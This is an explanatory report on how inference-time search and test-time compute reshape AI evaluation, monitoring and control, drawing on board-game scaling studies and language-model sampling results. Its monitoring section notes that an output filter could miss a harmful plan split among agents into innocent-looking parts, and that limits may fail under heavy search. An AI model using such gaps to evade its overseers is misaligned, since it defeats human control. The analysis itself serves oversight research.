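# Oversight when AI capability comes from inference-time search rather than training

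## Training compute, inference compute and what oversight acts on

AI oversight is the work that developers, governments and outside testers do to find out what an AI system can do, monitor it in use, and limit the harm it could cause. Most of its methods date from when a system's ability depended mainly on its training. Since late 2024, the computation that a trained system uses on each task has become a more important source of ability. Much of that computation goes into search, which means generating and comparing several candidate moves, answers or plans before choosing one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, attributes capability gains since January 2025 increasingly to refinements after the main training run and to extra computation at the time of use. Earlier gains came largely from bigger models, more data and more computation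 in the initial training.

### Training a model and running it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a passage of text into a prediction of what comes next. The developer sets these numbers in training. During the first stage, pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adjusts the weights for particular uses, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. Training compute is the total computation used to produce the weights. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication.

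After training, a model's weights stay fixed until the next update, and each use of the model runs them on new input. Such a run is called inference, and the computation spent on it is called inference compute or test-time compute. It can be measured in tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads and writes. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the energy and economics of AI, equates one token with about 0.75 words. Each new token requires another pass through the network, so an answer twice as long takes roughly twice as much compute to write.

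*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares the compute used for pre-training with the compute used for one answer. Leaving out constant factors, pre-training takes N × D operations and one answer takes N × I, where N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens in the training data and I the number of tokens in the answer. Ord's round figures for a model of the GPT-4 generation are a trillion weights, ten trillion training tokens and a thousand tokens per answer. Pre-training then takes 10^25 operations and an answer takes 10^15, so the developer must serve ten billion answers before running the model has used as much compute as pre-training it. A single hard question given ten thousand times the usual compute would still use only a millionth of the pre-training compute.

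Commercial systems pass the ten-billion mark. According to *Photons = Tokens*, Google's models were processing about 980 trillion tokens a month by mid-2025, which is roughly a hundred times the training data in Ord's example. The common picture of a model that takes a lot of compute to train and little to run therefore holds for a single answer but not for total use.

Training compute, in the sense used here, covers only the run that produced a given set of weights, so it leaves out most of what the developer spent on working out how to produce them. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were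 never released. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs accounted for about 23% and 12% of R&D compute spending.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending, put the 2025 compute costs of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at about $4.1 billion for training and research and $2.7 billion for inference. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

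For oversight, when training and inference compute are used matters more than how much of each is used. The developer fixes training compute before release, and it is the same for every task, but inference compute can be chosen for each task. Ord points out that a user can use a thousand times the normal amount on a deep mathematics problem and the normal amount on an easy one. A customer may make that choice months after the developer finished its safety tests.

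### What the extra computation does

A system can use more compute at run time in three broad ways. The model can reason for longer, writing out intermediate steps before answering. It can attempt the task many times, and a selection rule then picks one result. Or the software around the model can explore a tree of partial solutions, extending the branches that look best, or divide the work among a team of agents (models that can use tools and act over many steps).

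The intermediate text in the first method is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates it with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a trace immediately answered "a sugar cube" and fitted an explanation to that guess. A reasoning model carried out a small search in ordinary sentences. It went through the riddle line by line, proposed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues and settled on coffee beans.

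Trying many times helps only if a verifier, which scores or checks candidate answers, can tell good results from bad ones. For computer code, the verifier may be a set of unit tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. For mathematics, it may be a proof checker. Where no such check exists, developers often use another model as the judge, and that model makes errors of its own.

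### Direct and amortised optimisation

Two chess players may be equally strong in a quick game but choose their moves differently. The first works out how her opponent could reply to each promising move, what she could play after that, and which line leaves her best off. The second plays by feel, making the move that his experience of thousands of similar positions suggests. If they both had an hour for one move, the first could use the extra time to calculate further, but the second would have little use for it.

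Beren Millidge's 2022 post *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* calls these two styles direct and amortised optimisation. Direct optimisation searches for a good answer to each problem as it arises. Amortised optimisation uses training to fit a function that maps problems to solutions, so a new problem needs only one evaluation of that function. The term comes from accounting, where amortising a cost means spreading it over time. Collecting the examples and fitting the function takes a lot of work, but that work is spread over all later uses.

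A little notation shows where the budget enters. Let x be the task, a a candidate answer, U(x, a) a score for how good that answer is, and A(B) the set of candidates that the system can examine with a budget B. Then

direct: answer = the a in A(B) with the highest U(x, a)

amortised: in training, choose weights φ that minimise Σ L(f(xᵢ; φ), yᵢ); in use, answer = f(x; φ)

In the second line, xᵢ and yᵢ are example problems and their solutions, f is the network, and L measures how far its output is from the given solution. A reader proposed much the same formula for the direct case in a LessWrong comment on *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, and its set of candidates also grows with the compute allowed. Raising B enlarges that set and can change the answer without any change to the system. The amortised formula has no B when the network is used.

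The two kinds of system therefore need different descriptions. To predict the calculating player, an observer needs to know her goal and how far she can look ahead. The observer can then say something about her play even in positions that are new to both of them. Her past moves are a weaker guide, because a longer think may turn up a line she has never played. Millidge makes the general point that, with enough compute, a planner's behaviour can diverge arbitrarily far from its previous behaviour. The goal is less informative about the player who goes by feel, because he repeats and extends what worked in the past, whether or not it serves the goal in the current position. The practical way to predict his play is to watch him in a sample of positions and assume that new ones will resemble the sample.

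Millidge concluded from this that the safety of a powerful direct optimiser depends almost entirely on whether its goal is safe. With an amortised optimiser, he argued, the designer can also shape the training data, and sudden jumps in ability are less likely. The claim about amortised optimisers is the weaker one. It relies on the finding that performance improves smoothly and predictably as models and datasets grow, but that finding concerns inputs like the training data. One commenter doubted that it could predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, since nobody can list every way an input may be unfamiliar. Another observed that a developer may spend its compute on generating the training data, in which case the learned response can include whatever a search would have found. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned this way.

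There is also a dispute over whether trained networks search internally. Millidge allowed that training might produce a function that performs a search, but thought this hard for current networks because a single pass has a fixed length and cannot branch and loop as a tree search does. Some readers found this overconfident, given how well language models imitate people pursuing goals. Others replied that learned habits can look goal-directed without any search. Neither side offered a measurement that would settle the question, so it is safest to use "amortised" only to describe how a system uses its run-time compute.

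Most systems of practical interest combine the two. AlphaGo, an earlier Go program from DeepMind, used a trained network to suggest moves and judge positions, and a search to compare the lines of play that followed. Switching off the search in its successor, AlphaGo Zero, lowered its playing strength from far above the best humans to about that of a professional. A language model writing a reasoning trace combines the two more loosely. Each token comes from a learned response, but the model then reads what it has written and can build on it or abandon a line of reasoning that fails. Millidge called this a very basic form of direct optimisation two years before developers began to train models specifically for it.

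The LessWrong discussion also includes an example from language models in which either training or inference can produce the same improvement. Suppose a developer has a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer. The developer can use it to train the language model until its first answer tends to score well, or leave the weights alone, generate many answers to each question and show the user the one with the highest score. The first method uses compute in advance and changes the model, while the second uses extra compute on every question, and an inspector who examined only the weights would not detect it.

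### Evaluation, monitoring and control

Oversight has three jobs, each of which relies on its own assumption about the trained model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, groups monitoring and intervention under "control". This report separates them because extra search affects them differently.

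Evaluation before release means testing a system on tasks to judge what it could do in the hands of its users, including malicious ones. Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out the system's best performance. An evaluation assumes that the trained model has a level of ability that a sample of runs can reveal and that will stay the same after release. Casper and Mindermann qualify this assumption, writing that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst possible, and that results may depend substantially on the configuration, meaning the tools, memory and other software (the scaffold) around the model. The configuration should also include the token budget, which is the largest number of tokens the model may use on one attempt.

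Monitoring during use means observing a running system for signs of harm. A monitor may read the inputs, the outputs, the reasoning trace or the activity inside the network, and it may be a simple filter, an event log or another AI model. All of these depend on harmful work leaving a sign in the material the monitor reads, and on the system behaving in use much as it did when engineers tuned the monitor. A filter that checks each chatbot answer before the user sees it works well when a single answer contains all of the harm. It would miss a plan that several agents had divided into innocent-looking parts, and it would not check the attempts that a verifier had discarded.

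Control, in the narrower sense used from here on, means limits on a system's actions or its use of compute, such as a closed test environment, a rule that a person must approve certain actions, or a cap on tokens. Whoever sets these limits has to assume how capable the system is. A barrier that holds when a system has little inference compute may fail when the same system has enough to try every weak point in turn.

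Several laws and company policies use training compute to determine which models receive oversight. Ord describes the approach as an attempt to regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". It is appealing because an inspector can examine an object once and knows where it is.

Measurements on current language models challenge this picture. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, tested six models with far larger token budgets than testers usually allow. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens increased scores by about 12 percentage points on average. Part of that gain came from runs in which the software told the model whether each submission was right, feedback that many real tasks do not provide.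 Without it, the gain was about 8 points. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, extra tokens made almost no difference.

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that the accuracy of six reasoning models fell substantially, and at very different rates, when researchers cut their allowance in steps from 256,000 tokens to 1,000. The researchers applied the limits to answers already generated, so the models could not adapt by writing shorter ones, and the drop is probably steeper than a user would see. Even so, a ranking of models made at one budget need not hold at another. This raises the question of what oversight should act on when the same weights are weak at one budget and strong at another.

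## How search and network strength trade off in board games

Board games give the cleanest measurements of how far run-time search can make up for a weaker network. Researchers can train networks with different amounts of compute, give each one different amounts of search, and play all the combinations against one another. The results place them on a single scale of playing strength.

Most of these experiments use AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), or a closely related program. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) gave the program only the rules of each game, and it learned the rest by playing against itself. In a match, it chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores likely moves and replies one position at a time, guided by a trained network.

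### One search, step by step

The search builds a tree of positions. The root is the current position, each branch is a legal move, and every other node is the position that follows from a move. Given a position, the network produces a policy, which assigns a probability to each legal move, and a value, which estimates the result from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

The program stores three numbers for every move a in the tree. P(a) is the policy's probability for the move, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and Q(a) is the average value of the positions reached through it. The program then repeats a three-step routine, called a visit, as often as its budget allows. Some papers call a visit a playout, a simulation or a search, and some count the nodes in the tree instead of visits.

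1. Selection: starting from the root, the program follows the move with the highest score, and does the same at each position below, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The score is Q(a) + c × P(a) × √ΣN / (1 + N(a)), where ΣN is the total number of visits to all moves from that position and c is a constant.
2. Expansion: the program adds the new position to the tree and runs the network on it once to get its policy and value. If the game has ended there, the rules supply the result instead.
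3. Backup: the program passes the value back along the path to the root, adds one to N for each move on the path, and updates each average Q. The sign changes at every level, since a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

The first part of the score, Q(a), favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second part favours moves with a high probability and few visits. A larger c means more exploration. At the end of the search, the program plays the move with the most visits. This is safer than playing the one with the highest average, because an average over one or two visits may come from a single bad estimate. In the opening moves of its training games, the program chooses at random in proportion to the visits, so the games differ.

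*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) gives the example of a move that wins a pawn but allows a dangerous reply. To see how the search would handle it, suppose there are three legal moves with invented probabilities: a capture with 0.6, a developing move with 0.3 and a pawn push with 0.1. Let c be 1, let Q start at 0 for an untried move, and let √ΣN count as 1 on the first visit, as in Braun's program. The table gives each move's score before each visit and the value the visit returns.

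| Visit | Capture | Developing move | Pawn push | Move selected | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Capture | +0.1 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Capture | −0.7 |
| 3 | −0.02 | 0.42 | 0.14 | Developing move | +0.2 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 | Developing move | +0.2 |

On the first visit, the capture has the highest score, and the network gives the resulting position a slightly favourable value of +0.1. On the second visit, the capture scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.40, which is still the highest, so the search follows it one move deeper, to the opponent's most likely reply. The network values that position at −0.7 for the original player, which lowers the capture's average to (0.1 − 0.7)/2 = −0.3. Before the third visit, the capture's score is −0.3 + 0.6 × 1.41/3, or about −0.02, and the search switches to the developing move.

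Before the fifth visit, the developing move scores 0.40, the pawn push 0.20 and the capture 0.10, so the fifth visit goes to the developing move, which becomes the most visited. A program that used only the policy would have played the capture. The search changed the choice by running the same network five more times on other positions, with its weights unchanged.

Each visit normally runs the network once, so the compute for a move is roughly the number of visits times the compute for one run. That product is the budget B in the earlier formula for direct optimisation.

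### What search adds to a fixed network

Researchers usually report strength as an Elo rating. If a player is rated d points above its opponent, its expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of about 76%, and a 400-point lead about 91%, equivalent to ten wins for every loss. Each study sets its own zero point, so rating gaps within a study are more meaningful than comparisons of ratings between studies.

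AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, dropped to about professional strength without its search. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports a rating of 3,055 Elo for the network alone, close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015. With five seconds of search per move, the same network reached 5,185. AlphaGo Lee, which beat the world-class professional Lee Sedol in 2016, was rated 3,739.

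The 2,130-point gap implies odds of about 200,000 to one against the network without search. No tournament could measure such odds directly, so the figure means only that this network would almost never win. The same researchers tested two improvements in network design with search switched on, and each added roughly 600 points. Removing the search therefore lowered the rating by more than the two improvements together had raised it.

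*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimated the strength of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, on a rating scale for human professionals. Without search, its latest network rated about 2,738, the level of a weak professional. Eight playouts per move added about 325 points, enough for a place in the world's top 500. Beyond 128 playouts the program was superhuman, and at 512 it was about 1,762 points stronger than without search and more than 600 points above the best human. Testing the network only without search would therefore have missed the program's superhuman strength.

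KataGo's rating rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of visits. Stronger and weaker versions of the network gave similar lines at different heights. But the slope varies. Between 8 and 512 playouts, each doubling added about 240 points on average. For an earlier KataGo network, Wang and colleagues extrapolated a gain of 834 points between 1,600 and 80,000 visits, or only about 150 per doubling.

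The ratings on the human scale depend on a chain of comparisons. KataGo without search won 27 of 3,200 games against the earlier network with 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then linked that network to ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 games against four leading professionals. The chain assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, A will beat C by a predictable margin, but the same paper describes an opponent that beats KataGo in most games and loses to amateurs. A separate check supports the estimate for the network alone, since a slightly weaker version ranked at about the level of a top-100 European player on an online Go server.

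Braun's chess program gives a longer curve. Its network has 6.3 million weights and took two and a half days to train on eight consumer graphics cards, which cost $43.20 to rent. Braun rated it in 100-game matches against Stockfish 13, a conventional chess engine, at several fixed search limits.

| Program | Search per move | Elo | Gain over no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | none | 3,055 | |
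| | 5 seconds | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| KataGo (Go) | none | 2,738 | |
| | 8 playouts | 3,063 | 325 |
| | 512 playouts | 4,500 | 1,762 |
| Braun's program (chess) | none | 1,658 | |
| | 100 visits | 2,456 | 798 |
| | 1,000 visits | 2,925 | 1,267 |
| | 10,000 visits | 3,114 | 1,456 |
| | 100,000 visits | 3,251 | 1,593 |

Returns diminish in chess. Going from 100 to 1,000 visits added 469 Elo points, the next tenfold increase added 189, and the last added 137. Part of this flattening may come from the Elo scale, because strong chess programs often draw, and Silver, Hubert and colleagues note that frequent draws compress Elo differences. In Braun's match at 100,000 visits against the stronger opponent, 56 of the 100 games were draws. The larger searches also examined up to 16 positions in parallel, which saves time but can make each visit less useful. The curve therefore shows how the program performs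 as someone would actually run it, which is what a tester needs to know.

### Better networks need less search

A stronger network can also make up for less search. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish, then the champion chess program, examined about 60 million. AlphaZero still won 155 games of a 1,000-game match, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time, searching about one ten-thousandth as many positions. In shogi, it won 46% of its games against the champion program Elmo with a hundredth of Elmo's thinking time.

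These ratios count positions and are a poor measure of compute. Stockfish evaluated each position with a formula that experts had designed by hand and that took little compute, whereas AlphaZero ran a large neural network on specialised chips. The comparison does show that a network that guides the search well can make it unnecessary to search most of the tree.

It can be hard, however, to make up for a weak network with more search. Braun trained a smaller chess network, with 13.4 times fewer weights, on positions and search results from the larger one's training games. With 100,000 visits, the small network reached 2,873 Elo, slightly below the 2,925 that the large one reached with 1,000. Even allowing for the size difference, the small network used about seven times as much arithmetic per move.

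Comparing networks by arithmetic alone also makes small ones look stronger than they are in practice. In another of Braun's tests, a network 13 times smaller than its teacher matched it when given 850 visits to the teacher's 64, which is roughly equal arithmetic. On real hardware, however, the small network could complete only 186 visits in the time the large one needed for 64, and with 186 visits it trailed by 166 points. A third small network was 176 points behind its teacher when both had 25 visits and 258 points behind when both had 250. The better network gained more from the same extra search, so search and network strength partly complement each other.

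### Jones's experiments with Hex

These results compare a few programs at a few settings. Measuring the exchange rate between training and search requires varying both compute budgets over a wide range. Jones (2021) did this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* using Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their two sides wins. The rules are short, and a larger board makes the game harder. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones could set perfect play at zero Elo and measure how far below that other programs fell.

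Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by playing them against one another, with 1,024 games per pairing. Training took about 500 hours of graphics-card time, and the matches took about another 100.

For each board size, Jones plotted the best rating that any snapshot had reached for a given amount of training compute. On every board, the curve stayed flat at the level of random play, then rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and flattened at perfect play. On the rising part, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo. Each one-step increase in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. Curves fitted to the small boards predicted the large ones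 well, and the error shrank quickly as Jones added more small boards to the fit.

All of those results used a search of 64 nodes per move. Jones also varied the search from 1 node to 512 on the 9×9 board, without training the networks further. The rating of each snapshot followed an S-shaped curve as search increased, so extra search helps a given network a great deal within a middle range of budgets and adds little outside it.

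Jones then compared snapshots that had reached the same rating by different routes. Ten times more training compute could replace about 15 times the test-time compute, until the search was down to a single node and there was nothing left to remove. If C is the training compute and I the inference compute per move, the combinations of equal strength satisfy

C^1.18 × I = constant

because 10^1.18 is about 15. A developer who halves the training compute must then search about 2.3 times as much on every move to keep the same strength. Together with the 500 Elo per tenfold training compute, the rate implies that ten times more search is worth roughly 425 Elo on the straight part of the curve.

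### Why the exchange might work

Jones offered a simple model of how compute affects win rate. Two players each draw as many random numbers as they have units of compute, and whoever draws the highest number wins. If one draws 200 numbers and the other 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the player with twice the compute wins two thirds of the time. In Hex, doubling the training compute adds about 150 Elo, which corresponds to a 70% win rate. Because the two figures are close, Jones suggested that playing Hex might amount to picking the best from a pool of strategies whose size is proportional to compute, though he added that the match could be a coincidence.

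Results from two other games are evidence against the model as a general law. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five tokens on a board with rotating quarters. They measured the effect of training compute with an exponent α, where a player with k times its opponent's training compute should win k^α games for each one it loses. The random-number model implies that α is exactly 1. Jones's Hex data give an α of about 1.3, but Connect Four and Pentago both gave 0.55, so a player with twice the training compute wins only about 59% of games. Neumann and Gros could not tell whether the difference comes from the games or from their networks, which varied only in width, while Jones's also varied in depth.

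A small amount of search can stand in for a large amount of training, although Jones had expected the two to be poor substitutes. Training a 9×9 network can take hundreds of millions of times as much compute as playing one move. Jones's explanation is that search at test time has to optimise for only one position, while training has to optimise over the whole distribution of positions that might come up. Most training prepares the network for positions that a particular game will never reach, and search uses no compute on those. This explanation is plausible, but Jones did not test it with a separate experiment.

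### The exchange rate near perfect play

A constant exchange rate is a simplification. Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended the Hex experiment in a 2023 report for Epoch AI. They fitted one S-shaped curve to the effect of training compute and another to the effect of search, then added the two to predict the rating. To isolate the effect of search, they used only models whose size and training were scaled by a single rule.

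When both curves are S-shaped, the amount of search needed to replace a given amount of training depends on where the program is on each curve. It takes a lot of search to replace a little training when the training curve is still steep and the search curve is nearly flat, but a modest increase in search can replace a lot of training when the training curve has flattened and the search curve has not. Villalobos and Atkinson found both situations in Hex. Weak players needed about 40 times more search to make up for 10 times less training, while strong players needed only about 13 times more search to make up for 40 times less training.

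The trade-off disappeared close to perfect play. Above about −500 Elo, larger networks alone could not reach the required strength, and more search became necessary. At the very top, a single combination of training and search minimised both kinds of compute, so using more of one could not reduce the amount needed of the other. Even where the trade-off existed, extra search never replaced more than about 1.6 orders of magnitude of training in these fits.

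By the end of its training, Braun's chess program was easier to strengthen by adding search than by training it further. Further training was bringing only small gains, and Braun expected more of it to add perhaps tens of points. Increasing the search from 10,000 to 100,000 visits added 137 points with no additional training.

### How many moves make training worthwhile

The exchange rate describes the compute needed for a single move, so which option uses less compute overall depends on how many moves the program will play. In a worked example for 9×9 Hex, a program is trained with 10^17 operations, the upper limit Jones set for that board, and searches 64 nodes per move, using 4 million operations to evaluate each node. The 4 million is a round number between the operations per node for the small network that was enough for perfect play and those for the largest networks Jones trained.

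- Compute per move with full training: 64 × 4 million = 2.56 × 10^8 operations.
- Saving from a tenfold cut in training: 10^17 − 10^16 = 9 × 10^16 operations.
- Extra compute per move at Jones's rate: 14 × 2.56 × 10^8 = 3.6 × 10^9 operations.
- Break-even point: 9 × 10^16 / (3.6 × 10^9), or about 25 million moves.

The extra search takes 14 times the compute of the original search, which the program would have used anyway. If each player makes 30 moves in a game, 25 million moves are more than 800,000 games. An operator who wants to play a thousand games needs only about a tenth as much total compute with the less-trained network as with the more-trained one. A company that serves millions of games would use less compute overall by training more and searching less.

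A second tenfold cut in training would reduce total compute only up to about 170,000 moves, because it saves a tenth as much training compute as the first and adds 15 times as much search per move. These figures extrapolate beyond the data, since the first cut already needs a search of 960 nodes and Jones tested at most 512. The break-even point also depends on the exchange rate between training and search. At the rate Villalobos and Atkinson found for weak players, a tenfold cut reduces total compute up to about 9 million moves, and at their rate for strong players, a fortyfold cut does so up to about 33 million. Near perfect play there is no break-even point, because the less-trained network cannot reach the same strength with any amount of search.

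The pattern extends beyond Hex. Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to make their widely used models cheap to run and to reserve stronger versions, which use more inference compute, for a few customers or their own staff. In the Hex example, an inspector who recorded only training compute would rate the program that relies on search at a tenth of its rival, even though the two are equally strong. The calculation assumes that the operator has to pay for training, which someone who already has a copy of the weights does not.

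### How far the result carries over

Even in board games, more compute does not always produce a stronger network. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained agents for checkers and Oware, a traditional game of sowing and capturing seeds. With search fixed at 300 steps per move, larger networks were stronger up to a point and then became weaker. The agents had not reached perfect play, since Oware agents trained with different settings achieved higher ratings.

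Neumann and Gros linked the decline to the structure of the games. In Connect Four the possible positions keep branching out, while games of Oware and checkers converge on a fairly small set of endings, which appear very often in the training data. The larger networks became better at these endings and worse at the early positions that matter more. For such games an exchange rate based on network size would be misleading, because the larger network might need more search to match the smaller one.

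In their earlier study, Neumann and Gros also gave Connect Four agents of different sizes the same compute per move, so that a small network could search up to a hundred times more positions than the largest. Larger networks still won, but only up to a certain size. Each compute budget therefore had a best network size, which generally grew with the budget. The result supports a trade-off in another game, but it does not confirm Jones's factor of 15, which was measured in one game on one board size.

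The result is harder to extend beyond games because AlphaZero's search relies on features that few real tasks have. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues listed the knowledge built into AlphaGo Zero, and the main item was perfect knowledge of the rules. The search uses the rules to list every legal move, compute the exact position after each move, and determine who has won when the game ends.

When a search has a complete list of moves, it cannot miss an option altogether, although it may explore some options very little. Connect Four has at most 7 moves per turn and Pentago at most 288. A person planning a research project or a negotiation has no such list, and the best next step may be one that nobody has thought of.

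Exact simulation matters more as the search goes deeper. A Go program can compute the exact board position 50 moves ahead, and it can abandon that line without affecting the actual game. If each simulated step had a 2% chance of being wrong, a 50-step line would be free of errors only about 36% of the time. Deeper search would then increasingly explore situations that could not occur. Outside a simulator, trying an action may also be slow, expensive or impossible to undo.

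A clear result at the end of a game provides a check on the network's estimates. An earlier version of Braun's chess program lacked this check in very long games, which it cut off and scored using the estimate from a shallow search. It also trained less on endgames, so it became poor at finishing won games, and more games reached the length limit. At the worst point, 27 to 32% of games reached the limit, and more than a third of the training examples used an estimate in place of a real result. The program recovered after Braun restored the endgame positions, used a full search at the cut-off, and made several other changes. Most real tasks provide only an estimate of this kind.

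Search can also help in games with hidden information. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites earlier work in which both training and inference improved play in such games, including Diplomacy, where several players negotiate in ordinary language and choose their moves in secret. Even in Diplomacy, the rules specify the permitted moves, their consequences, and what counts as winning. Outside games, the closest match is a task with an exact verifier, such as a proof checker. For tasks without one, the Hex experiments give a reason to expect some trade-off between training and search, but no basis for estimating its size.

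## How language models turn inference compute into capability

A language model has no list of legal moves to search, so it produces its candidates by sampling. The software draws each token at random according to the probabilities the model assigns, so two runs on the same question usually give different answers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* calls longer reasoning "sequential scaling", many separate attempts "parallel scaling", and a mixture of the two "hybrid scaling".

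The main results that drew attention to these methods appeared between July and September 2024. In July, *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured what a model gains from thousands of attempts at one problem. In August, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of searching for an answer. In September, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length. Current models far exceed the scores in these studies, but developers still use the methods.

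### Longer reasoning traces

Developers teach models to reason at length by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For mathematics problems the usual procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes several reasoning traces for one problem, each ending in an answer.
2. A checker compares each answer with the known solution.
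3. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that the tokens in successful traces become more probable and those in failed traces less probable.
4. The process repeats over a large set of problems.

The model can learn to reason without being shown how. Habits such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach become more common during training because traces that contain them are more likely to end in a right answer. These habits use tokens, so traces tend to get longer as training goes on.

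OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that o1 improved steadily both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking. Two charts showed this on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* reads them as showing that 100 times more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, while 100 times more training raised it from about 33% to about 66%. The training axis can only mean the compute for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* points out that if it meant total training compute, OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with very incomplete pre-training.

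Accuracy in both charts rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, as playing strength does in board games. For o1, each tenfold increase in inference compute added about 30 percentage points. Ord found a similar slope for Anthropic's first reasoning model on another version of the AIME, and for several OpenAI models on a set of abstract puzzles. For other combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy levels off below 80% or rises more slowly.

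### Repeated sampling and pass@k

In repeated sampling, the software runs the model k times on the same prompt and keeps one result. Suppose each attempt solves the task with probability p. The attempts are independent, because each one starts afresh and cannot draw on the others, so the chance that all k fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

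If each attempt has a 2% chance of success (p = 0.02), the chance of at least one success is 18% in 10 independent attempts, 87% in 100 and 99.4% in 250. For small p, a 90% chance of at least one success takes about 2.3/p attempts, or about 115 here.

Scores on a whole benchmark rise much more slowly than this. The next table shows why with an invented benchmark of three tasks. The last column gives the curve for a single task whose p equals the benchmark's average for one attempt.

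| Attempts | Task with p = 0.5 | Task with p = 0.02 | Task with p = 0.0004 | Benchmark average | Single task with p = 0.173 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 0.04% | 17% | 17% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 18% | 0.4% | 40% | 85% |
| 100 | 100% | 87% | 4% | 64% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 33% | 78% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 99% | 100% |

The chance of solving a task rises from near zero to near certainty as the number of attempts grows by about two orders of magnitude, but this rise begins after more attempts for some tasks than for others. After the first few attempts, most of the remaining gain has to come from tasks the model is very unlikely to solve on any single attempt.

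On many benchmarks, −log(average pass@k) falls approximately as a × k^(−b), where a and b are constants. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that this happens only if the number of tasks with success probability near p is proportional to p^(b−1) when p is close to zero. The more tasks there are with a tiny p, the smaller b is and the more slowly the average pass@k rises. Data from 128 competition mathematics problems fit this explanation, because the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially even though the average failure rate did not.

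It is risky to judge from a few attempts what many would achieve. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it will fail all of its first 100 attempts 37% of the time, yet 1,000 attempts would almost certainly produce a success. Brown (2025), in *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, tried to predict the results of 10,000 attempts from the first 100. Fits that combined a few per-attempt success probabilities missed by about 23% on average. A smooth curve, exp(a × k^b), where k is the number of attempts and b is negative, missed by about 2.5% once Brown left out a benchmark of formal proofs that it fitted badly.

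Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek up to 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults. The share of faults fixed by at least one attempt rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Repeated sampling could also be cheaper than using a better model. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with OpenAI's GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39.

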